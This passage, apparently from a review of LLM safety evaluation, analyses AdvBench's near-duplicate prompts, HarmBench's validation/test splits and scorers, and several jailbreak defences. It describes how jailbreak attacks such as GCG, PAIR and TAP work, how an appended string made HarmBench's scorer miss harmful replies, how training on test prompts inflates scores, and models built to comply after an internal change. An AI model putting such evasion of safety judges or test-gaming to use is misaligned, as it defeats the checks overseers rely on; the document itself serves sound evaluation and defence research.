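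Chao and colleagues think the differences probably reflect the mix of harm categories, and with only 18 AdvBench behaviors, each one moves the rate by more than 5 points. Another possible explanation is that attackers developed some of these methods on AdvBench, so the methods may work better on its prompts. In that case, reuse would make a model look less safe on the old prompts, the opposite of the effect of training on them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and because every prompt came with an attack, it provides little evidence about how often models refuse plain requests.

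### How many different requests AdvBench contains

A practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues said that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially. Golchin and Wetter measured how many by computing the embedding similarity of every pair of instructions with a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They counted an instruction as unique if its similarity to every other instruction in the dataset was below a chosen threshold. There is no agreed threshold, so they tried values from 0.70 to 0.99. They also ran the procedure on an equally large random sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

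The earlier figure of more than 45% near-identical instructions is for a similarity threshold of 0.95. At 0.99, where two texts are almost exact copies, more than 11% of the instructions still had a match. At 0.85, only about 11% of the instructions were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems.

Golchin and Wetter consider the mathematics problems a lenient standard because nobody expects them to be especially varied, but this is debatable. Word problems describe different people and objects, while harmful instructions are short and often begin in the same few ways, which can push up their similarity even when the requests differ. HarmBench is a better comparison, since its standard behaviors are also short harmful instructions. Only 16% of those had a match at 0.85, compared with about 89% in AdvBench, so the format alone can't explain most of AdvBench's redundancy.

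For their own experiments, Golchin and Wetter treated instructions with a similarity above 0.90 as duplicates and kept one at random from each group, which left 207 of the 520. This figure can't be compared directly with the share of unique instructions, because it includes one instruction from each group of duplicates. Six rewordings of one request, for example, add one to the 207 even though none of them is unique.

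The redundancy gives some requests extra weight in the score, because a model's success or failure on a repeated request counts several times. Golchin and Wetter point out that small samples can make this worse, because several of the sampled prompts may come from one group of similar requests. Researchers can avoid this by selecting 50 instructions by hand, but random sampling doesn't reliably prevent it.

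The audit's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much near-duplicates can affect a random split into training and test data. Suppose a developer trains on a random 80% of AdvBench and tests on the rest. More than 45% of the test instructions have a near-identical partner somewhere in the dataset, and each partner has about an 80% chance of being in the training set. So at least 36% of the test instructions should have a close copy in the training set, even though no instruction appears in both sets. With the same invented refusal rates, this overlap would raise the reported refusal rate by about 10 points.

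### What a clean run on AdvBench can prove

The number of different requests also limits what a perfect score can show. Kaur considers a model that produces no harmful responses on a benchmark of $n$ prompts and compares two hypotheses about it. Under one, the model has an elevated harm rate $p_u$. Under the other it has an acceptable rate $p_s$, which Kaur usually sets at half of $p_u$. If the prompts are independent, a model with harm rate $p$ gets through all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. A clean run therefore multiplies the odds that the model is the riskier kind by

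$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

The smaller this number, the stronger the evidence of safety. To bring it down to some target $\tau$, a tester needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]}$$

prompts. With an elevated rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, cutting the odds in half takes 138 prompts, and cutting them to a tenth takes 458. AdvBench's 520 instructions are enough for both if they are all independent. The 207 that remain after removing duplicates are enough only for the first.

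The next table applies the formula to three sample sizes. The third column starts from a 50% chance that the model is the riskier kind. The last column gives the highest harm rate compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence.

| Independent prompts | Odds of the riskier kind divided by | Chance it is the riskier kind | Upper limit on harm rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 1.3 | 44% | 5.8% |
| 207 | 2.8 | 26% | 1.4% |
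| 520 | 13.7 | 7% | 0.57% |

A perfect score on 50 prompts barely helps distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. It does show that the harm rate on such prompts is unlikely to be as high as 10%, which may be enough for someone comparing crude attacks.

This analysis assumes that prompts are independent, meaning that once we know a model's harm rate, its response to one prompt gives no further information about its response to another. Two wordings of the identity-theft request fail this condition. Counting AdvBench as 207 independent prompts is only an approximation. It undercounts by assuming that a second wording adds nothing, since models sometimes refuse one wording and accept another. It may also overcount, because the 207 prompts still come largely from one model imitating 50 examples.

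Kaur suggests a standard correction from survey statistics. When prompts come in groups of average size $m$, and responses within a group have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of prompts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

AdvBench has 520 instructions in 207 groups, so $m$ is about 2.5. If responses within a group always agree, $\rho$ is 1 and the effective number of prompts is 207. The claim of a tenfold shift in the odds requires 458 prompts, and a correlation of only about 0.09 is enough to bring the effective number below that. Kaur describes putting the effective number into the formula as a rough guide, and unequal group sizes would lower it further. The claim of a twofold shift is much safer because it requires only 138 prompts, which is below the effective number even at a correlation of 1.

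Other uses of the benchmark need far more prompts. For a harm rate of 0.1%, a tenfold shift takes 4,602 prompts. Comparing two models is also harder than vouching for one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, Kaur puts the chance at 22.6%, even assuming independence. Small differences between models on an AdvBench leaderboard are therefore mostly noise.

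Training on the test prompts weakens the evidence because it lowers the harm rates used in the formula, and removing duplicates can't fix this. In a more general version of the formula, Kaur replaces $p_u$ and $p_s$ with the probabilities that a test draws harm from a risky model and from an acceptable one. If the two probabilities are equal, a test that finds no harm doesn't help distinguish a risky model from an acceptable one, however long the test is.

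Suppose that training on AdvBench cuts both possible harm rates on its prompts to a tenth, from 1% and 0.5% to 0.1% and 0.05%, but leaves the rates on other requests unchanged. Even if all 520 instructions were fully independent, a clean run on them would then divide the odds of the higher rate against the lower by only 1.3, instead of 13.7. A clean run on 50 prompts that the model had never trained on would provide about as much evidence.

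## HarmBench's validation and test splits

Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench in February 2024, seven months after AdvBench, because the results of earlier studies could hardly be compared. They counted at least nine different evaluation setups in previous work on automated attacks. With scorers that look for stock phrases, changing the response length alone changed the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%. No standard length existed, so HarmBench fixes it at 512 tokens.

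Mazeika and colleagues also objected that some methods were evaluated on the same metric they optimized. PAIR and TAP, two automated attacks, use a judge model to score each attempt, and their developers used the same judge to report the final results. Such a search can find responses that the judge wrongly scores as harmful as well as responses that are harmful, and the reported success rate counts both. HarmBench therefore has separate behaviors and scorers for development and final measurement. Before HarmBench, only the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, which Mazeika and several of the same colleagues organized, had offered an official set of held-out behaviors.

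### The 510 behaviors and how they are divided

HarmBench has four functional categories. The 200 standard behaviors are short requests like AdvBench's. The 100 contextual behaviors each pair a passage of text with a request, such as a voter's profile with a request for an email persuading her that the other party is stuffing ballot boxes. The 100 copyright behaviors ask for song lyrics or passages from books, and the 110 multimodal behaviors come with an image, such as a photograph of a lock to be picked.

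Mazeika and colleagues tried to avoid AdvBench's repetition. Counting rewordings of the same behavior only once, they found 58 distinct behaviors in AdvBench and 510 in HarmBench. They also wanted requests for which a model would give more help than a search engine. In a small trial, Google searches were enough for half of 20 sampled AdvBench requests but for none of 20 of HarmBench's contextual behaviors.

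The official split assigns 100 behaviors to validation and 410 to testing. The paper gives the number of validation behaviors in each category, and the test numbers follow by subtraction.

| Category | All | Validation | Test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Contextual | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Copyright | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| All text behaviors | 400 | 80 | 320 |
| Multimodal | 110 | 20 | 90 |
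| Total | 510 | 100 | 410 |

HarmBench created its validation and test splits by stratified sampling, which draws separately from each combination of functional category and subject, and then adjusted the numbers by hand. It later revised its list of subjects, so the splits match closely by subject but not exactly.

The released files seem to differ slightly from the paper. Two later studies, *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) and *StructTransform* (2025), count 159 standard behaviors in the test set, which leaves 41 for validation. *For Research Purpose Only* counts 80 text behaviors in the validation set, so one of the other text categories presumably has 19 instead of 20. The difference is too small to affect any result, but it explains why papers report on 159 standard behaviors instead of 160.

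### The rule against tuning on the test set

Mazeika and colleagues forbid developers from tuning attacks or defences on the test behaviors, or on any "semantically identical" ones. Their stated reason mostly concerns attacks. If researchers adjust a method by hand for each behavior, it is no longer automated, and they can't tell how well it would do on a new behavior. A defence tuned on the test behaviors can simply learn to refuse those particular requests.

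The ban on semantically identical behaviors rules out paraphrases. If the test set contains "Write out the lyrics of Yesterday", a developer may not train on "Recite the lyrics of Yesterday". The developer may still train on requests for different content, such as the lyrics of "Imagine", or a passage from one Harry Potter book when the test set contains a request for a passage from another. The close match that Preeti and colleagues found is of this last kind.

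The rule applies wherever the training requests come from, so a developer can break it without having looked at HarmBench. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reports that 24 of AdvBench's 520 instructions are requests for how to make a bomb. HarmBench also covers bomb-making. Anyone who trains on all of AdvBench would have to compare all 520 instructions with HarmBench's test behaviors. Mazeika and colleagues set no similarity threshold, and as the lyrics examples showed, neither word overlap nor embeddings can reliably determine whether two requests are the same.

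### Separate scorers for development and testing

The test scorer for everything except copyright is a version of Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues trained to imitate GPT-4's judgments. In each of 15 rounds, they collected 10,000 to 15,000 responses and added the ones that the two models judged differently to the training data. The validation scorer is a smaller model, Mistral 7B, trained on half of the same data. Developers may use it, or a scorer of their own, to check attempts while they work. Mazeika and colleagues write that developers may "under no circumstances" optimize against the test scorer.

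Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* that if a developer uses a scorer to block every response it judges harmful, and then uses the same scorer to measure the ASR, the result will be zero however many harmful responses the scorer misses. They knew of no good criterion for ruling out such circular defences, so they had people judge the responses instead.

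An attack gets a milder version of the same advantage. Suppose a scorer wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, and a search makes up to 20 independent attempts, stopping at the first flagged response. Even if the model never gives a harmful response, the search has a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of a false success. Across many such searches, a second scorer with unrelated mistakes would flag only about 5% of the final responses. If it repeated half of the first scorer's mistakes, it would flag about a third.

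HarmBench's validation scorer agrees with human labels 88.6% of the time, and its test scorer 93.2%. Mazeika and colleagues report that the validation scorer made 51 errors and the test scorer 41, with 26 in common, and conclude that the scorers are distinct enough to keep the test valid. But if their errors were independent, the scorers would share only three or four across the roughly 600 labelled responses. The test scorer repeats about half of the validation scorer's mistakes, perhaps because both were trained on GPT-4's labels or because some responses are hard to classify. Using a separate test scorer therefore removes much of the advantage of optimizing against the validation scorer, but probably not all of it.

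One of the published figures must also be wrong or come from a different set of labels. The test scorer's 41 errors fit 93.2% agreement on about 600 labels, but 51 errors on the same labels would mean 91.5% agreement, and 88.6% agreement would mean nearly 70 errors.

Mazeika and colleagues measured the test scorer's accuracy on labels they had also used during development. They adjusted GPT-4's instructions to do well on those labels and tracked the scorer's accuracy on them from round to round. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked a compressed version of the scorer on 596 of the labelled responses and found that it agreed with the human labels 90.1% of the time. It caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were harmless according to the human labels, so it tends to overstate the ASR.

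Results on new responses are mixed. Chao and colleagues found only 78.3% agreement on 300 examples, largely because the scorer flagged many of the 100 harmless ones they had included to test its sensitivity. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* compared scorers with human ratings of 1,361 responses and found this scorer far closer to the human ratings than the six older methods tested. The 78.3% figure therefore probably doesn't reflect its accuracy on ordinary attack results, but it suggests that the scorer may be unreliable on harmless prompts.

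Anyone can download the test scorer, so only the rule stops a developer from optimizing against it. Gao used an automated search to add a short string of text to each of 30 harmful responses that the scorer had confidently flagged. The scorer then failed to flag 21 of them, even though the harmful content was still there.

### What a held-out half cannot show

The split separates near-duplicates well. In Golchin and Wetter's audit, about 16% of HarmBench's standard behaviors had a fairly close match in the dataset, at a similarity threshold of 0.85. If each has one match and the split ignored similarity, a test behavior's match has about a 20% chance of being in the validation set. About 3% of the standard test behaviors, or five of 160, would then have a close match there. The same kind of estimate for a random split of AdvBench gave at least 36%, even at a much stricter threshold.

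The same few people wrote the behaviors in HarmBench's validation and test splits, working from one summary of four companies' usage policies, and stratified sampling then made the splits as similar as possible. This similarity lets a developer check that a method wasn't tuned to particular behaviors. It also makes the test set in-distribution for anyone who trains on the validation set, which HarmBench's rule allows.

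Preeti and colleagues' experiment with their own split of HarmBench is an extreme example. Versions of their model trained on one part refused nearly all of the other part, but a version trained on AdvBench prompts instead refused almost no HarmBench requests. The high scores therefore did not measure refusal in general, even though the test requests were kept out of the training set.

The rule also depends on companies choosing to follow it. The test behaviors are public, and a company that keeps its training data secret can train on them, or on paraphrases of them, without anyone finding out. It could also do so by accident if it collected prompts from many sources without checking them against HarmBench.

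*AgentHarm* (2024), a later benchmark that tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks with software tools, offers a partial remedy. It divides its 440 tasks into 44 for validation, 264 for public testing and 132 that its creators keep private. A model that does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones has probably been trained on the public ones. However, the private tasks come from the same 110 base behaviors or from others by the same team, so they can reveal contamination but are still in-distribution for a model trained on the published tasks.

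### How later papers used the split

*WildTeaming at Scale* followed the procedure closely. It used the 41 standard validation behaviors to choose the best configuration of its attack and to run ablations (trials with parts of the method removed), then reported its main results on the 159 test behaviors. *StructTransform* also reports results only on those 159.

Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 models and tested the results on HarmBench's whole text dataset. The paper justifies ignoring the split on the grounds that the fine-tuning did not involve HarmBench. That is a fair argument, because the test set is no cleaner than the validation set if nobody has used either for development. But the training data were proprietary, so readers can't check them for requests that mean the same as HarmBench's. Also, another team made one of the three modified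 versions, and the argument applies to it only if that team didn't use HarmBench either.

It is not immediately clear which behaviors Volkov tested. According to the appendix, Volkov left contextual behaviors for future work, but the percentages in the results tables fit categories that add up to all 400 text behaviors.

Using all 400 behaviors instead of the 320 test behaviors adds little precision. For an ASR near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.9 percentage points with all 400, 5.5 with the 320 test behaviors, and 11 with the 80 validation behaviors. *For Research Purpose Only* reports its HarmBench results on those 80, and *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025) uses them for additional evaluations. Both uses follow the rule, which only restricts tuning on the test set, but the results are noisier than results on the test behaviors and not directly comparable with them.

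In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built models that refuse normally but comply after a small change to their internal state. They followed HarmBench's scorer split, using the validation scorer to monitor training and the test scorer to judge the final experiments. They split the behaviors their own way, using the first 100 to monitor training and choose which version of each model to keep, and 60 later ones to test plain harmful requests. They also filtered their training data against every behavior in the evaluation. They disclose that some other experiments reused the first 100, so readers can tell which results come from fresh behaviors, but the official split would have made comparison with other papers easier.

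Other papers are less clear about which behaviors they used. *Membrane* (2026), which describes a defence for AI agents, divides the 400 text behaviors into 80 for training and 320 for evaluation. These sizes match the official validation and test sets, but it is unclear from the description of the split whether the behaviors match too. If the 80 were drawn at random, about 64 would come from the official test set. The paper's own evaluation would still contain no exact copies of training requests, but anyone who later tested the trained defence on the official test set would be using many of the requests it was trained on.

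*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) selects 50 behaviors from a pool of 278, which contains five whole subject categories and so mixes validation and test behaviors. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) praises the division into 100 and 410 behaviors as a way to prevent overfitting, but its description of the data doesn't identify which part the models were tested on. These examples are too few to show how common each practice is, but they show that "tested on HarmBench" can refer to 50, 80, 159, 320 or 400 behaviors, with or without a separate development set.

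### Whether other benchmarks have a comparable split

JailbreakBench does not split its 100 behaviors into validation and test sets. To protect the scorer, Chao and colleagues do not allow submitted attacks or defences to use the benchmark's judge, and they reserve the right to check successful attacks by hand. But they publish the attack prompts made from the 100 behaviors and expect developers to train models on them. Although this may well make models safer, the benchmark will then test a defence trained on those prompts with requests that were already in its training data.

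*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* describes no development split for its 313 prompts. The researchers did keep the responses used in their human evaluation out of the training data for their fine-tuned scorer. But about 11,000 of that scorer's roughly 15,000 training examples came from HarmBench, so it is not a fully independent check on HarmBench's scorer.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and also has no development set. Only 26 of the requests are identical to ones in the earlier datasets it drew on, so it is less exposed to exact overlap with older training data than benchmarks like JailbreakBench. However, it gives no guidance to developers who want to train on some of the 440 requests.

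Without an official split, researchers have to make their own. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which studies a defence, removed the prompts that StrongREJECT shares with AdvBench, leaving 288 from StrongREJECT and 520 from AdvBench, then randomly split each set in half for training and testing. This keeps exact copies of one benchmark's test prompts out of the other's training half, but near-duplicates within AdvBench can still end up in both of its halves. By the earlier estimate for a random split, adjusted to equal halves, at least 22% of the AdvBench test instructions, or nearly 60 of 260, should have a close copy in the training data.

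## Defences trained on HarmBench requests

A developer who builds a defence uses harmful requests to train the model, to choose among the trained versions, and to measure the chosen version. HarmBench's rule keeps its test behaviors out of the first two steps. The second step is easy to overlook because the model never trains on the requests used for it. But suppose a developer makes ten versions that would each fail on 20% of unfamiliar requests, tests them all on the same 100 requests and reports the best result. If the versions' errors are independent, luck alone lowers the reported attack success rate (ASR) to about 14%. The real effect is usually smaller because versions of one model tend to fail on the same requests.

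Defences also have to generalize to both new requests and new attack types. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse "Write out the lyrics of Yesterday" when an attacker adds a string of odd characters. If the model also refuses a request for the lyrics of "Imagine" with a similar string, the defence has generalized to a new request. If it refuses the "Yesterday" request when the attacker presents it as a scene in a play, the defence has generalized to a new attack type. A test can be in-distribution in one respect and out-of-distribution in the other.

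### R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues published a defence called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) together with HarmBench. It trains a model against GCG, the automated attack that Zou and colleagues introduced with AdvBench. GCG adds a string of text to a request and keeps changing the string to make a harmful reply more likely.

GCG needed 20 minutes to produce one test prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is too slow to run from scratch at every training step. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 test cases, each with a prompt and the harmful text it is meant to elicit. At each of 500 steps, it picks eight cases at random, improves their prompts with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and trains the model on the improved cases. The improved prompts stay in the pool, so the attack keeps adapting as the model changes. Every 50 steps, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool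 to keep the cases varied.

The training minimizes the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big(1 - f(t \mid x)\big) \;-\; \log f(r \mid x) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $f(t \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the harmful text $t$ after the prompt $x$, and $r$ is a fixed refusal. The first term, the away loss, trains the model to make the harmful text less likely, and the second, the toward loss, trains it to make the refusal more likely. A model could do well on both by refusing everything, so the third term is an ordinary fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a set of harmless conversations.

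Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B. GCG had an ASR of 5.9% on the resulting model, compared with 31.8% on Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the models that had resisted GCG best until then (6.3% and 31.9% on the test behaviors alone). The R2D2 model was more vulnerable than Llama 2 7B Chat to PAIR and TAP, which work differently from GCG. They use one language model to rewrite a request in readable prose until another model complies. On the test behaviors, PAIR and TAP each succeeded about 9% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat, but 47.8% and 61.9% of the time, respectively, against the R2D2 model.

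Zephyr 7B is a better baseline because it was trained from the same base model with similar code, but without safety training. The next table compares it with the R2D2 model on HarmBench's standard and contextual test behaviors. All figures are attack success rates (ASRs) in percent.

| Attack | Standard, Zephyr | Standard, R2D2 | Contextual, Zephyr | Contextual, R2D2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (plain request) | 84.9 | 1.3 | 87.7 | 50.6 |
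| GCG | 88.7 | 0.0 | 91.4 | 23.5 |
| PAIR | 69.2 | 57.2 | 86.4 | 65.4 |
| TAP | 84.3 | 78.6 | 91.4 | 76.5 |

The defence generalized poorly to new attack types. In the standard columns, GCG never succeeded, while TAP succeeded almost as often as it had against Zephyr. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may need to include several diverse attacks.

The first row involves no attack, so it measures how the models respond to new requests. The R2D2 model refused or failed to carry out nearly all the plain standard requests but complied with half of the contextual ones. Contextual requests are harder for most models, and the average ASR across all models tested was 46.7% for contextual requests and 23.8% for standard ones. But without the training, Zephyr did about equally badly on both, so the training helped much less with contextual requests.

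On contextual behaviors, plain requests succeeded twice as often as requests with a GCG string. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned to refuse requests containing such strings, which would mean it had learned to recognize the attack more than the harmful requests themselves.

Mazeika and colleagues do not state where the requests in the pool came from when they describe the method and its settings. HarmBench's validation set has only about 80 text behaviors, so it could not have supplied 180 different requests, though it may have supplied some. GCG succeeded on 22 of all 400 text behaviors, made up of 20 of the 320 test behaviors (6.3%) and 2 of the 80 validation behaviors (2.5%). The lower rate on validation behaviors is consistent with the model having trained on them, but with so few successes the difference could easily be chance.

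### Distributional adversarial training

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that adversarial training leaves gaps because it covers too few wordings of each request. A model may withstand an elaborate attack but comply when someone translates the same request or puts it in the past tense. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), writes more training prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in masked words anywhere in a text. It can therefore take a harmful reply and generate requests that might have led to it.

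The researchers took 100 HarmBench behaviors. For each, they gave the diffusion model a compliant reply and had it write 1,000 matching requests. They sent these to the model they wanted to defend, used a StrongREJECT judge to score the responses, and kept the 16 requests per behavior that worked best, for a total of 1,600. They then trained the model on these requests while an automated attack altered the numerical vectors that represent the words, which is much faster than searching for text. The losses resemble R2D2's, except that the third term keeps the model's predictions on ordinary conversations close to those it made before training.

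Hu and colleagues say that the behaviors come from HarmBench's "training split", but HarmBench officially has only validation and test sets. The validation set has 100 behaviors, but 20 of them come with images, which these text-only models can't process. It is therefore unclear whether the 100 training behaviors include some from the official test set. The researchers used quicker "proxy evaluations" to choose which versions to test fully, but they don't specify which requests these contained. They tuned the training settings on an earlier defence and reused them for DAT, which, if anything, favors the earlier defence.

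The final score is based on JailbreakBench's 100 behaviors and five kinds of attack. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B as attack success rates (ASRs) in percent. In the last column, a behavior counts as a failure if any of the five attacks succeeded on it.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Repeated plain requests | Diffusion-written requests | Any attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
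| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

DAT has by far the best overall result, but its lead comes from the diffusion-written requests. On each of the other four attacks, at least one earlier defence did as well or better. The diffusion attack uses the same method that wrote DAT's training prompts, so DAT was the only one of these defences trained against it. The pattern was the same on a second model, Qwen2.5 14B, where DAT failed on 18% of behaviors and MixAT on 75%, and the diffusion attack again accounted for most of the difference. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* likewise trains its defence on scenarios generated by its own attack, with reasoning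 and replies added by a Llama model.

There is still a good argument for counting this result. The diffusion-written requests are closer to ordinary language than GCG's strings, and in Hu and colleagues' tests they transferred much better between models. They may therefore represent many wordings that real users would try, and a defence that fails against them on 77% of behaviors has a serious weakness. But the five attacks do not include past-tense or translated requests, the two examples that motivated the method, which would have tested more directly whether DAT closes the gap.

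DAT's lower attack success rate (ASR) than MixAT's is probably due less to familiar requests than to the familiar attack. JailbreakBench labels 27 of its behaviors as coming from HarmBench or the competition before it, so some of DAT's training requests may reappear in the test. Even if DAT resisted all 27 only because it had seen them, its ASR without that advantage would be at most 63%, still below MixAT's 77%.

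Hu and colleagues also varied the training prompts. When they raised the number of diffusion-written prompts per behavior from 1 to 16, the ASR of the diffusion attack fell from 54% to 22%. With the 16 least effective prompts for each behavior instead of the 16 most effective, the ASR was 61%, worse than with a single effective prompt. The choice of prompts therefore mattered at least as much as their number. But the number of behaviors did not change, so the experiment varied only the wording of the requests.

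Their mathematical argument has the same limit. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ be the model's expected loss under attack on the harmful requests that occur in real language, and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ its expected loss on requests from the diffusion model. They prove that

$$\left|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}} - \mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}\right| \leq 2M\varepsilon$$

where $M$ is a limit on the size of the loss and $\varepsilon$ is the average distance between the requests the diffusion model would write for a given harmful reply and the requests that lead to that reply in real language. A better diffusion model makes $\varepsilon$ smaller. But the proof assumes that the harmful replies themselves come from the full range found in real language, while in the experiments they come from 100 behaviors. At best, then, the bound covers new wordings of those 100 requests. It gives no assurance about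 a different request.

The training made the Llama model more robust, but it also reduced the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model answered from 66% to 46%. Most of the other adversarially trained versions also answered close to 46%.

### Consistency training

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start with models that refuse a plain harmful request but comply when an attacker wraps it in other text, such as a role-play. They train the model to respond to the wrapped request as it does to the plain one. One version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), trains the model to repeat its own refusal. The other, activation consistency training (ACT), trains it to match its internal activations on the wrapped request to those on the plain one.

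The researchers took plain requests from HarmBench, made several wrapped versions of each, and kept only the cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on the model. The method deals mainly with attack types. It has no refusal to copy when the original model answers a plain harmful request, so it relies on earlier safety training to teach the model which requests to refuse.

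Irpan and colleagues also used HarmBench to select the final version of each model. They trained each model with several learning rates and chose the version that best balanced safety on HarmBench with helpfulness on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. They do not say whether the HarmBench requests used for selection differed from those used for training. If the requests were the same, the selection would favor versions that fit the training requests closely. This would not inflate the final scores, which come from other datasets, but it could lead the researchers to choose a worse version.

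The final safety tests used ClearHarm, a separate collection of harmful requests, and the harmful adversarial prompts in WildGuardTest. With the attacks added, the two sets contained 1,068 and 2,040 prompts, respectively. BCT reduced the attack success rate on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on ClearHarm and from 47.2% to 8.4% on WildGuardTest. ACT reduced it only to 52.2% and 24.0%. BCT helped the smaller Gemma 3 4B less, reducing its attack success rate on ClearHarm from 88.8% to 33.7%.

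These results are good evidence that the training generalizes to requests from other sources, although Irpan and colleagues do not report a check for overlap with HarmBench. Part of the improvement may come from a general increase in caution. After BCT, Gemini answered 73.1% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from WildJailbreak, down from 98.1%. The researchers had left out the harmless examples that developers normally add to prevent this, and they expect adding them would help.

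The evidence on new attack types is less direct, because the published results combine attacks that the model had seen in training with attacks that it had not. If a share $u$ of the test prompts used unseen attacks, the ASR on those prompts is at most the overall ASR divided by $u$. For Gemini on ClearHarm, even if only a quarter of the prompts used unseen attacks, the ASR on those prompts could not exceed 11.6%. The defence must therefore have generalized to unseen attacks, unless they were very rare in the test or weak to begin with. For Gemma 3 4B, the bound would be 67% even if half the prompts used unseen attacks, which is too high to be informative.

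### Honeypot training

In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) try to make a model's failures less dangerous. They use "honeypot" to mean a reply that an automated judge would probably classify as harmful but that contains no usable instructions. Their training makes both harmful replies and honeypots less likely, and teaches the model to prefer a honeypot to a harmful reply.

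The researchers took about 5,000 harmful requests and replies from the training set for circuit breakers, an earlier defence, rather than taking training requests directly from HarmBench. They had a model without safety training write honeypot replies, and used HarmBench behaviors for the evaluation. The researchers chose their settings using attacks that alter the model's input vectors. They then tested the chosen versions, without further tuning, against a different type of attack, which uses a language model trained by reinforcement learning to rewrite requests.

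Simko and colleagues probably used the same HarmBench requests to select their settings and to produce their final score. They do not name the split, but they base one set of results on 41 behaviors and the two main sets on 123 and 205 items, which are three and five times 41. The official validation set has 41 standard behaviors, so these may well be the ones they used. If so, they still kept to HarmBench's rule, because they did not use the test set.

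Honeypots improved three of the four defences tested against the learning attacker. For Qwen-3 8B with a simple defence that makes harmful text less probable, they reduced the average ASR across four judges from 74.0% to 53.0%. This average excludes StrongREJECT, the judge the attacker was trying to satisfy, and so avoids the circularity that HarmBench's separate scorers are meant to prevent.

The exception was Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers. Honeypots lowered its ASR from 51.8% to 46.5% on the attacks used for selection, but raised it from 47.4% to 54.6% against the learning attacker. Simko and colleagues note that the selection picked the strongest preference for honeypots, which seems to have been a poor choice for the new attack. With only 41 behaviors, a rise of 7 points could also be noise. The researchers tuned a further attack on the defence's own training requests, and adding honeypots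 made it more successful in three of four cases.

### The three uses of requests compared

The consistency training experiment has the clearest separation between training requests and final tests, while the honeypot training experiment is a cleaner test of a new attack type. None of the four experiments reports a separate score for cases where both the request and the attack were new to the defence, which deployed models will often face.

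| Defence | Requests for training | Requests for selecting the version | Requests for the final score | Attacks in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 180 test cases, source not stated | not stated | HarmBench, with separate results for the test behaviors | GCG, used in training, and others |
| DAT | 1,600 prompts made from 100 HarmBench behaviors | not stated | JailbreakBench, partly related to HarmBench | diffusion-written requests, used in training, and four others |
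| Consistency training | 830 to 1,330 examples made from HarmBench | HarmBench and OR-Bench | ClearHarm and WildGuardTest | seen and unseen attacks, reported together |
| Honeypot training | about 5,000 from the circuit-breaker set | HarmBench, probably 41 behaviors | probably the same 41 behaviors | a different type from those used for selection |

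## Circuit breakers and the removal of benchmark prompts from training data

The roughly 5,000 requests and replies that Simko and colleagues used for honeypot training came from an earlier defence called circuit breakers. For *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the set, then deleted every example whose wording was too close to a HarmBench behavior, a step known as decontamination. How far a clean result can be trusted after decontamination depends on how well the filter recognizes related requests.

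### How circuit breakers work

A model that has started a harmful reply tends to continue it, so an attacker who gets past the initial refusal can often get the rest. Circuit breaker training changes the model's internal representations of harmful content, which are the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text, so that a harmful reply breaks off into a refusal or gibberish.

The training uses a circuit breaker set of harmful requests and replies, and a retain set of text that the model should handle as before. Let $r(x)$ be the original model's representation of a text $x$, and $r'(x)$ the representation in the model under training. The two losses are

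$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(r(x_s),\, r'(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \lVert r(x_r) - r'(x_r)\rVert$$

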